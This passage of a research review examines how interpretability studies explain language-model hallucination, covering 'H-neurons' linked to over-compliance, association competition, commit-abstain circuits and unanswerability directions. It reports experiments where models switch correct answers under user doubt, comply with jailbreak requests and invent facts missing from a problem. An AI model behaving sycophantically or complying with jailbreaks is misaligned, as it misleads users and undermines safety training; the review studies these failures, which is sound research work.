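Gao and colleagues suspected that H-neurons reflect what they call over-compliance, a general tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model that guesses at an obscure trivia question is complying with the expectation that it will answer. If so, changing the neurons should also change the model's behavior on other tests of compliance.

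They multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 silences the neurons, 1 leaves them alone and 3 triples them. They used four tests:

| Test | What the model faces | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers | answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | a passage with fabricated information and a question about it | giving the passage's answer |
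| Sycophancy | a user who doubts its correct answer | switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | a forbidden request, worded to get past safety training | giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with α on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, which would mean a rise of roughly 9 and 7 percentage points between silencing the neurons and tripling their activations. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, sycophancy rose and then fell, perhaps because strong scaling pushes activations outside their normal range.

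This is causal evidence about compliance, but not about false recall. Gao and colleagues used closed-book questions to find the neurons, but they do not report how scaling the neurons changed the error rate on such questions. They also chose the penalty λ partly to keep TriviaQA performance high when the neurons were suppressed, so a good score under suppression would be partly a result of that choice.

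Compliance may not be a single tendency, either. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. The outputs were so similar that a classifier reading only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, yet from layer 14 onward a linear boundary perfectly separated the modes in the model's activations. The modes also relied on different attention circuitry, although a few neurons could influence all three. If sycophancy has several sources, a rise in sycophancy is weaker evidence of a single underlying trait.

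### The neurons may push the two errors in opposite directions

FaithEval is the most relevant of the four tests because it is the only one that gives the model a passage to answer from. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, describes it as measuring whether a response adheres strictly to the given context, even when that context is flawed. Gao and colleagues used the part with counterfactual passages. Their "compliance rate" is the model's accuracy under FaithEval's own scoring, but they treat a high score as a fault rather than a success.

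So amplifying H-neurons makes the model more faithful to the passage, and silencing them makes it less so. A model with silenced H-neurons should answer "Ukraine" more often when given the altered text about Brazil.

If the same neurons also cause false recall, the two failures share a component, but no single setting of it minimizes both. Silencing the neurons would reduce false recall but lead to more answers that override the passage.

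The compliance account works better for passages that lack the answer. A model given only the lines about the Ramayana is under the same pressure to name a country as a model with no passage, so silencing H-neurons should make the model more likely to abstain in both cases. FaithEval includes unanswerable questions that could test this, but Gao and colleagues used only the counterfactual ones.

| Setting | Error | What the account predicts if H-neurons are silent | Evidence |
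|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | false recall | fewer errors | two later studies found no improvement |
| Passage conflicts with memory | answering from memory | more errors | FaithEval results agree |
| Passage lacks the answer | supplying an answer anyway | fewer errors | not tested by Gao and colleagues |

### Do the neurons come from pretraining?

Gao and colleagues argue that H-neurons arise during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They applied the classifiers from their six finished models to the pretrained versions of the same models, and the classifiers still ranked errors above correct answers more often than chance. The weights of H-neurons also mostly changed less than those of other neurons when developers later trained the models to follow instructions.

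Their explanation is that predicting the next token rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, so a model learns to guess. That is plausible, but "compliance" is then an odd name for what the neurons do, because a model that has only learned to continue text has no instructions to comply with. The neurons may do something more basic, such as activate when the model guesses with little evidence, and later training may then adapt them to pleasing users.

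### Later studies confirm the signal but not the special neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and found that prediction still worked. With nine neurons or fewer, the detector for Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open.

Silencing the neurons lowered Gemma's TriviaQA accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons from the same layers did not cause the same drop. This confirms that the neurons as a group affect answers, though a remedy for false recall should have raised accuracy. Because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, the model may have abstained more rather than misstated more facts. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%, so false recall does not simply rise or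 fall with their activation.

The particular neurons matter less than the original study suggested. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a penalty of this kind keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Refitting the classifier on resampled data changed the selection noticeably, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

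Yet a detector trained on TriviaQA still scored 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The detectors trained on BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neurons in common, but each still did better than chance on the other's questions. Different sets of neurons can therefore track the same signal, so finding different neurons for false recall and unfaithful answers would not show that the two have different mechanisms.

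Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) got a more negative result from a wider test. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, they trained detectors on six domains in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested every detector on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain a detector was trained on and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature and that each kind of knowledge involves its own population of neurons.

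However, the domains differ in task format as well as subject. The model had to answer open trivia questions, choose among legal holdings, label the sentiment of financial news, answer multiple-choice science questions, make moral judgements, and decide whether code had a security flaw. A neuron that is active whenever the model answers "yes" would predict errors in a domain where the model gives that answer too often, and correct answers in one where it gives it too rarely.

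An effect like this could explain why some detectors did much worse than guessing. In Nemotron 4B, the detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that these domains share a style of structured reasoning, but they are also the two in which the model picks from a list of options. Cavus and colleagues used only question sets that asked for free-form answers, and detectors transferred between them considerably better.

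The drop to 0.563 is good evidence that a detector built on trivia won't work on an arbitrary new task, but weak evidence for separate mechanisms. It has no direct bearing on unfaithfulness to a provided passage, since none of the six domains included a test of that.

A smaller experiment in the same study poses a more serious problem for the compliance account. Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the H-neurons in three models, on 200 questions per domain, and the error rate within a domain changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. They conclude that H-neurons indicate hallucination but can't be used to control it, at least in such small numbers. The neurons that indicate hallucination may also be quite specific. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) applied CETT to invented references and found different neurons for different fields of a reference.

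### How one competition could produce both errors

The second account places the common cause in what the model learned from its training data, whichever components store it. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, gave it a general form. They define the association between a cue, which is any set of words in the prompt, and a possible output as:

Ψ(output, cue) = log [ P(output, given the cue) / P(output) ]

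A positive value means the cue makes the output more likely. If cues act independently, their values add up, and the model errs when a wrong answer has a higher total than the right one.

In one of their examples, a model has to complete a name that starts with "El" and belongs to a successful singer born in New York. Elvis Crespo fits the description, but the model writes "Elton John", who was born in England. The cues "successful singer" and "El" outweigh "born in New York". Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, for which John composed songs, makes the error more likely, because mentioning the film gives the model another cue for him, even in a negative statement.

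The same competition could produce both errors in the case of Belarus and Romania. With the altered passage, the model may associate the two names with "Ukraine" so strongly that this outweighs the passage's "Brazil". Without a passage, its association between "Romania" and "Moldova" may be strong enough to outweigh "Ukraine". An example in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) seems to combine the two failures. The prompt describes Elon Ganor, a little-known person, but the model's internal representation shifts towards the much more common associations of Elon Musk, and the model gives Musk's name a far higher probability than Ganor's.

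To check that such associations come from training, Sun, Gai and colleagues used OLMo 7B, a model with public training data. They identified the words that triggered each error and counted how often training documents containing the trigger also contained the false output. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error when they changed the rest of the prompt.

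The explanation is different for very rare facts. If no cue is strongly associated with either answer, both totals are near zero and chance decides between them. The same formula describes the Elton John case, but there the error comes from a strong wrong association, so the remedy is to weaken the rival answer. For a very rare fact, the model lacks any useful association, so it needs more knowledge or should abstain.

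This account also risks being circular. If a model always picks its most probable answer, any wrong answer it gives must have scored highest, so any error could be attributed to a stronger association. The account explains errors only if researchers measure the associations separately from the errors, or change the associations and test whether the errors change.

### Errors on facts the model knows

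The most direct test is whether a model errs even when it has the relevant knowledge. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. For example, a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. A model that follows the familiar link between relativity and Einstein wrongly picks Einstein.

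Hu and colleagues also asked the model about the decisive fact for each scientist separately, to see whether it knew the fact. In another condition, they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt. The table shows results for four models, all since superseded, at the lower reasoning setting.

| Model | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
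|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |

In each row, more than half of the errors occurred on questions where the model could state both facts when asked directly. Ignorance still mattered, since Claude erred on 19.0% of questions where it knew both facts and 39.7% of the others. More reasoning sharply cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, but it had little effect on GPT's and slightly raised Gemini's.

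Hu and colleagues measured fame from Wikipedia page views, page length and external links, and found that every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They infer that the errors come from specific associations, such as between a person and an award, rather than from a general preference for famous people. A simpler reason may also be that a model is more likely to know the fact that rules out a famous candidate.

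Hu and colleagues' mathematical argument is less convincing than the experiment. It derives the odds of the wrong answer from how often each association occurred in training, but it assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change those odds. Under that assumption, only training frequency can decide the answer. An extension lets the prompt shift the odds by a limited amount, and a large enough advantage in frequency still produces the wrong answer.

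A second set of 500 questions comes closer to unfaithfulness, because the prompt contains the decisive information. In one question, the payroll office scans toll receipts, while the toll agency requires the original for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. A copy is enough, but one model chose the original. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

These errors suggest that a familiar association can override what a prompt states. The results on the scientist questions suggest the opposite for longer texts, because supplying the profiles nearly eliminated the errors, but those profiles agreed with what the models had learned. To show that one kind of association causes both failures, a study would have to alter the profiles and check whether the associations that mislead a model when it has no text also lead it to contradict the altered profiles.

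### Changing the associations, and how many errors they explain

Hu and colleagues could not inspect the internals of commercial models or count facts in their training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural. In a follow-up, *When the Wrong Key Wins*, an overlapping team (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) intervened on smaller open models. They invented 50 pairs of people, gave the people in each pair several facts in common, and continued training three models on text that linked one of those facts to one person more often than to the other, at five levels of imbalance.

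As the imbalance grew, all three models leaned further towards the person whom training had linked with the fact in the question. On Tong and colleagues' scale, the average effect rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2, and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3. This answers the worry about circularity, because the researchers set the strength of the association themselves. They trained only the last four layers of each model, so full pretraining could have a different effect.

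They also blanked out single keywords in the scientist questions by replacing each keyword's input vector with an average one. This shifted the model's preference between the two candidates about as much when it had answered correctly (0.500) as when it had answered wrongly (0.453). The model therefore relies on strong associations even when it answers correctly. Correct and wrong answers differed more in how often the keywords conflicted, with 19.3% of keyword pairs favouring opposite candidates for wrong answers and 13.7% for correct ones.

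Tong and colleagues sorted the errors by type, testing separately whether the model could supply the right knowledge and whether its answers were stable. In a distraction error, the model has the knowledge but follows a competing cue instead. DROP is a reading test whose answers depend on a supplied passage.

| Type of error | TriviaQA | Scientist questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 47.6% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
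| Missing knowledge | 37.4% | 43.0% | 24.0% |
| Distraction | 11.2% | 34.7% | 57.0% |
| Unstable answers | 2.4% | 15.3% | 9.8% |

Competition between cues accounts for most errors on the reading test but only about one in nine on closed-book trivia, where 85% of errors come from wrong or missing knowledge. Tong and colleagues warn against close comparison because the rules for sorting errors differed between the tests, but the difference is large. A stored falsehood could still count as a bad association in a broad sense, but not as a case of a competing cue overriding correct stored knowledge.

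Yu and colleagues found that when Llama-2 gave a wrong answer, it had usually retrieved the right one. By that measure, competition would account for a much larger share of wrong answers. Their models and questions differed from those of Tong and colleagues, but so did their standard for whether a model has the knowledge. Yu and colleagues required only that the right answer rank high at some layer, whereas Tong and colleagues tested whether the model could give it. Many right answers may be represented too weakly for the model ever to state them. In those cases, weakening a rival association would just lead to another wrong answer, and the model could avoid a false statement only by declining to answer.

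## The case for a shared last step: deciding whether to answer

A model should decline to answer a closed-book question about something it never learned, and it should also decline when the supplied passage doesn't cover the question. Recall and copying may use different components, but both must end in an answer or an abstention. If the same mechanism controls whether the model answers in both cases, a fault in that mechanism would cause false recall when there is no passage and unfaithful answers when there is one.

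There is good evidence that some internal components push a model towards answering or abstaining, and that altering them changes how often it declines to answer. It is unclear whether the same components do this with and without a passage. The largest study on this identified one set of components using a mixture of questions with and without passages, and did not compare the two kinds. Its unanswerable questions without passages were also ones that nobody can answer.

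### Features for known and unknown names

A model that registers whether a subject is familiar could use that signal to avoid guessing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features that carry such a signal. They had the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

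For each SAE feature, they computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

s = (share of unknown names that activate the feature) − (share of known names that activate it)

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.8. Reversing the score identifies features for known names. To find general features, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of subject. The highest-ranked ones were in the middle layers. The top feature for unknown names was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", altered versions of real titles.

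They then steered the chat versions of the models on 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline almost all of them. Editing the weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering also required a large added vector, about twice as long as the residual stream's own.

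The SAEs came from the pretrained models, before any chat training. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal for familiar names, which later training connects to refusal.

The same features also affect recall. The upper-layer attention heads that extract a subject's attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name feature increased it. So this mechanism acts before the heads extract an attribute, rather than only as a last step after recall, and it partly determines whether the right fact reaches the end of the prompt. A fault in it could cause false recall either by failing to trigger a refusal or by weakening the extraction of a fact the model knows.

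Ferrando and colleagues also found a separate feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that was more active just before a wrong answer than before a right one, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text it responds to statements that something is unknown, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This hints at a shared mechanism, because a report that leaves out the cause of a fire is much like a passage that lacks the answer. However, they used only closed-book questions to test how well the feature predicts errors.

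### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They trained more interpretable features to replace its MLP neurons and used them to map which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt. They then checked these maps by intervening on the original model.

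In one example, Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which contains an unfamiliar name, with "Pickleball", but declined to answer when asked the same thing as a chat question. In the map, the refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features for chat-formatted prompts in general appear to activate this group, so refusal seems to be the default in a chat, and the model answers only if something suppresses it. For a question about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed it.

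The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word like "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku refuse. For Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, none of the known-answer features were active, and Haiku declined to answer.

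If the same circuit operates when the model is given a passage, it would produce unfaithful answers in a similar way. Belarus and Romania are familiar names, so a question about them could suppress the refusal even if the passage is about the Ramayana. The "can't answer" features might well be involved, since they are active when the assistant disputes a question's premise or says it has too little information. But Lindsey and colleagues built this account only from questions without a passage.

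They also present it as only a partial explanation. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Their maps gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The study therefore shows that such a circuit exists, but not how many false answers it accounts for.

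### The commit-abstain margin

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering and abstaining more systematically, on questions with and without passages. They used ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

They measured the model's preference just before it writes the first token of its response. First, they listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

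Δ = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

Suppose that, after the question about Belarus and Romania, "Ukraine" has a logit of 14.0, "Moldova" 12.8 and "Unfortunately" 12.5. The margin is 14.0 − 12.5 = 1.5, so the model is about 4.5 times as likely to begin with "Ukraine" as with "Unfortunately". A negative margin means the model is more likely to begin with an abstention than an answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full response 97.6% of the time.

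Individual attention heads and MLP sublayers each contribute to the margin. In this example, earlier components might contribute +4.0 and later ones −2.5. The later components lower the margin, but not enough to prevent an answer. Nguyen and colleagues call this result "unsupported commitment" when the question is unanswerable.

They sampled 1,000 questions from each of three datasets:

- KUQ has no passages. Its unanswerable questions concern things like unsolved problems and future events.
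- SQuAD 2.0 gives a passage and a question about it. The unanswerable questions look plausible, but the passage does not answer them.
- MuSiQue requires the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. In the unanswerable cases, one of the necessary paragraphs is missing.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable ones. They had some information about answerability, but it did not always determine whether they preferred to answer.

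*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in models that reason at length before answering. The researchers gave five such models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. In one failure, a model was unfaithful to the text by inventing a $9.99 handling charge to complete a calculation. Yet by the end of the reasoning, probes classified problems as solvable or unsolvable with accuracy mostly above 80%.

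Liu and colleagues then monitored this internal signal and, when it appeared, intervened to encourage the models to abstain. The abstention rate rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. This fits the idea that the models often encode that information is missing but answer anyway.

### How the gating procedure finds a circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components behind the margin by attaching an adjustable gate to each candidate. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output, so 0 switches it off and 1 leaves it unchanged. The procedure, which keeps the model's own weights fixed, works as follows:

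1. Rank components by how much their contribution to the margin differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. Keep the top 72 to 87, depending on the model.
2. Train the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. From that starting point, continue training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate.
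4. Keep the components that resist. If a gate stays open under pressure to close, the component is "commitment-promoting". If it stays closed under pressure to open, the component is "abstention-promoting".

They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight. The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components (range 2.0% to 11.8%). About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP sublayers and the rest were attention heads. The circuit's contributions alone gave the same sign as the full margin 88.4% of the time.

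Commitment to answering tended to come before abstention. The contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the model's layers, both when it wrongly answered an unanswerable question and when it correctly abstained. After that, they turned sharply negative in the correct abstentions but kept rising until about 90% depth in the wrong answers. In the earlier layers of all ten models, more components also promoted commitment than abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a late correction often fails to overturn the commitment already accumulated.

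However, the labels are easy to misread, because the training favours components that help to separate the two kinds of question, whether they push towards answering or abstaining. In one of the study's examples, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but it counts as abstention-promoting because the model separates the questions better without it. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, even though a good abstention mechanism needs such a component.

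### Removing and amplifying the components

This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made models abstain less, when it should have made them abstain more. On average, 31.7% of held-out questions switched from abstention to an answer, and only 3.4% switched the other way. Removing these components also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, while removing the same number of random components lowered it by 0.069. Some of the removed components had probably been detecting unanswerable questions.

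Removing the abstention-promoting components also led to more answers. 17.1% of questions switched from abstention to an answer and 7.8% switched the other way, while AUROC fell by only 0.03. These components seem to affect how readily the model answers more than how well it separates the two kinds of question.

Amplification had more intuitive effects, at least when it was moderate. The table shows the average error rates when Nguyen and colleagues tripled each group's output.

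| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Triple commitment-promoting components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Triple abstention-promoting components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each intervention reduced one error by about as much as it increased the other. The components therefore causally affect how readily a model answers, but strengthening them does not improve its decisions about when to answer.

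They also multiplied the components' outputs by up to 1,000. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting components left wrong answers near their original rate in most models. They take this as evidence that abstention signals are intrinsically too weak.

A simpler possible explanation is that such extreme amplification makes the output meaningless. Only 17 tokens count as abstention, so nearly any meaningless token would count as an answer. The contrast would then come from how the study counts answers rather than from a difference between the components. Removing components could have a milder version of the same effect, which might partly explain why both removals produced more answers.

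### A policy that reads the circuit

The circuit is more useful for predicting whether a question is answerable than for controlling whether the model answers. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to make this prediction from the contributions of the circuit's components, and had the model abstain when the predicted probability was too low. On held-out questions, this method made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a rule that abstains when the margin is negative. It also cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network given the same number of random components reached only 69.4% accuracy, so the gain did not come merely from training a classifier.

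The margin is a sum, so it doesn't show how the individual contributions are distributed. If one contribution is +8 and six are −1, the margin is +2 and the model answers. A classifier given all seven numbers can learn that this pattern often accompanies an unanswerable question.

The next table breaks the results down by dataset, averaged over the ten models. The accuracy figures are for held-out questions.

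| Dataset | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Accuracy using the margin | Accuracy using the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ (no passage) | 32.8% | 24.3% | 70.7% | 92.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (passage) | 38.7% | 22.1% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue (passages) | 10.2% | 41.9% | 70.4% | 77.4% |

The policy also improved decisions on two datasets it had not seen, by an average of 4.6 percentage points on HotpotQA, which supplies passages, and 9.1 points on SelfAware, which does not. But the policy's training data included questions with and without passages, so these gains don't show that what a classifier learns from one kind of question carries over to the other.

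### One circuit or two?

The strongest reason for a shared mechanism here is that one small group of components is informative about both closed-book questions and questions with passages. But Nguyen and colleagues pooled the three datasets when they selected the candidates, and they report a single circuit for each model. They did not locate a separate circuit for each kind of question and compare the two.

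Suppose a model had 20 components that affect abstention only when there is a passage and 20 others that affect it only when there isn't. Pooling could produce a single list of 40, and a policy trained on the whole list would work in both settings even though they share no components. A better test would be to find the circuit on KUQ alone, remove it, and measure abstention on SQuAD 2.0, then repeat the experiment with the datasets swapped.

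The published error rates for each model roughly indicate what such a test might find. Across the ten models, the rate of answering unanswerable questions correlates at 0.74 between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The rate on KUQ correlates at only 0.52 with the rate on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.06 with the rate on MuSiQue. The tendency to answer when a passage lacks the information may therefore be partly separate from the tendency to answer unanswerable closed-book questions, although ten models are too few to be confident.

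Two worked examples in the study also look quite different internally. In the first, a Llama model with no passage confidently answered an open research question about monitoring multiple sclerosis. A single MLP sublayer within the circuit contributed +8.27 to a margin of +7.94. In the second, a Ministral model was asked whose key figures did return to the Scottish Parliament, given a passage saying that many key Labour politicians did not. The circuit's leading components favoured abstention by 5.22, yet the margin was about +1.4, so the push to answer came from elsewhere in the model. The model replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which the study counts as an error, though it is arguably a faithful correction of the question.

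Another problem is that KUQ doesn't test for false recall. Its unanswerable questions have no settled answer, whereas false recall usually concerns facts that exist but that the model failed to learn or retrieve. The model may also recognise a question about an unsolved problem from its wording, but "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" has the same form as questions it can answer.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of KUQ's questions reveals their labels. A classifier that used only the words in each question reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both KUQ and SelfAware. In each dataset, the answerable questions come from collections of factual trivia, while the unanswerable ones were written separately, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the style. The policy's largest gain, 21.6 points, was on KUQ, and some of it may have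 come from style rather than a signal of missing knowledge.

The study's scoring creates an even larger gap. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. If a model without a passage wrongly says that "Moldova" borders both Belarus and Romania, that counts as a correct decision to answer. If the model doesn't know and says so, that counts as a needless abstention. A policy trained on these labels therefore learns to answer even where the model's memory is wrong or empty. It could lower the measured rate of needless abstention while increasing false recall.

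### Does the signal carry over between settings?

A more direct test is to find a signal in one setting and apply it to the other without retraining. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They gave the models questions with passages that did or did not contain the answer. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a candidate direction. They kept the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when they added it to the model's activations.

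On questions with passages, adding the direction raised abstention to 96.8% for unanswerable questions, but also to 95.2% for answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. As with the Commit-Abstain Circuit, a strong intervention changed whether the model answered, almost regardless of whether the question was answerable.

An activation's extent along this direction also serves as a score for detecting unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues took directions found using passages and tested them on two datasets without passages, SelfAware and CREPE, whose questions contain false assumptions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's warnings that are right with the share of cases it catches. A perfect score is 100.

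| Dataset | Original cut-off | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 46–57 | 71–79 |
| CREPE | 36–46 | 59–62 |

The signal therefore carries over to SelfAware reasonably well, but only after the researchers choose a new cut-off using examples from that dataset. This is better evidence for a shared step than the pooled circuit, because a direction found on passages cannot have been fitted to SelfAware's wording. The researchers didn't steer the models on SelfAware, so we still don't know whether the direction affects abstention when there is no passage. SelfAware's unanswerable questions, like KUQ's, are also about opinion or philosophy, not facts a model failed to learn.

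Kamiński and colleagues found more mixed results. They trained probes on six models and three kinds of missing information: a mathematics problem that lacks a quantity, a passage that lacks the answer, and a question that nobody can answer. Probes transferred well between datasets of the same kind. Between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, for example, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. The wording of the questions can't explain the MuSiQue results, because each question appears once with a passage that answers it and once with a passage that doesn't.

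Transfer between kinds of question varied across models and datasets. A probe trained on SelfAware performed close to chance on one of the mathematics datasets, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.57. After the researchers removed the part of the activations that the wording could predict, the AUROC rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. Transfer in the other direction matters more here. A probe trained on mathematics and passages together reached an AUROC on SelfAware as high as 0.86 in one model but only 0.68 in another, even at the most favourable layer. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that it is unresolved whether models represent questions nobody can answer separately from those with missing information.

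They also found that a fixed cut-off can fail badly even when the signal is useful. In two models, a probe trained on the other kinds of question flagged 94–99% of mathematics problems for abstention but none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. In all four models they tested, instructing the model to abstain when appropriate worked better than the probe. One signal could still underlie abstention in every setting, but a detector would need a different cut-off for each.

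### Testing known names inside a passage

None of these experiments tests whether the features for known and unknown names also control abstention when a passage lacks the answer. The closest experiment is in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* by Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025). They searched a Gemma 2 model for SAE features that separated answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions, then tested those features on short texts about a person. For example, a text might say that someone saw an article about the actor Gerard Butler, or about an unknown person called Tania Scott, and the model must then say whether it knows that person's age. The text never gives the age, so a model can answer only if it recognises the name.

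The features from SQuAD mostly failed this test at layer 20. Other features at that layer did separate famous names from unfamiliar ones, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. At layer 31, a few of the SQuAD features did considerably better on the names. These results may mean that models represent unfamiliar names and missing passage information separately in the middle layers and that the two signals partly converge later, which would fit the idea of a shared last step. However, the evidence comes from a handful of features in one model, and an ordinary linear probe trained on SQuAD did badly on the names even at layer 31.

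Familiarity with names can't be the whole signal. Lavi and colleagues used RepLiQA, a dataset of invented documents that do not appear on the web, so the model could not know their contents in advance, whether or not the passage contained the answer. Yet the direction derived from RepLiQA transferred to SelfAware better than those from their other three datasets, with an F1 score of 78.67 after recalibration.

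In a decisive experiment, researchers would write passages about familiar and unfamiliar people, include the requested fact in half of each group, and tell the model to answer only from the text. If known-name features suppress a shared refusal mechanism, the model should invent missing facts more often about familiar people, and suppressing the known-name features should make it abstain. When a passage about an unfamiliar person does contain the fact, the unknown-name features should still favour refusal, so something else would have to override them for the model to answer.

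Even if this experiment succeeded, a shared last step could account for only some errors of each kind. When the answer in the passage is "Brazil" and the model answers "Ukraine", abstaining would also be wrong, because the model had two answers available and chose the wrong one. On a closed-book question, a model may retrieve "Moldova" as confidently as a correct fact, so a mechanism that responds to missing knowledge would not be triggered.

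## The case for dividing errors differently: by knowledge and certainty

Without a passage, a model that wrongly says Moldova borders Belarus may never have learned which countries do, or it may be able to name Ukraine if the question is reworded. A model given a passage may override what is in the text or add something the text leaves out. Each group probably mixes different kinds of failure, so dividing errors by whether the model had a passage may be a mistake. The alternative is to sort wrong answers by what the model knew and how certain it was.

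This division works fairly well for closed-book questions because it helps predict which errors researchers can detect and correct. It is much less clear whether errors made with a passage fall into the same groups, since few of the studies used passages.

### Testing whether a model has the knowledge

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, object that researchers usually classify errors by external features, such as whether the answer was in the context, rather than by the model's internal state. They use two axes instead, which give four kinds of wrong answer:

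| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | certainty misalignment | hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | uninformed guess | informed hedging |

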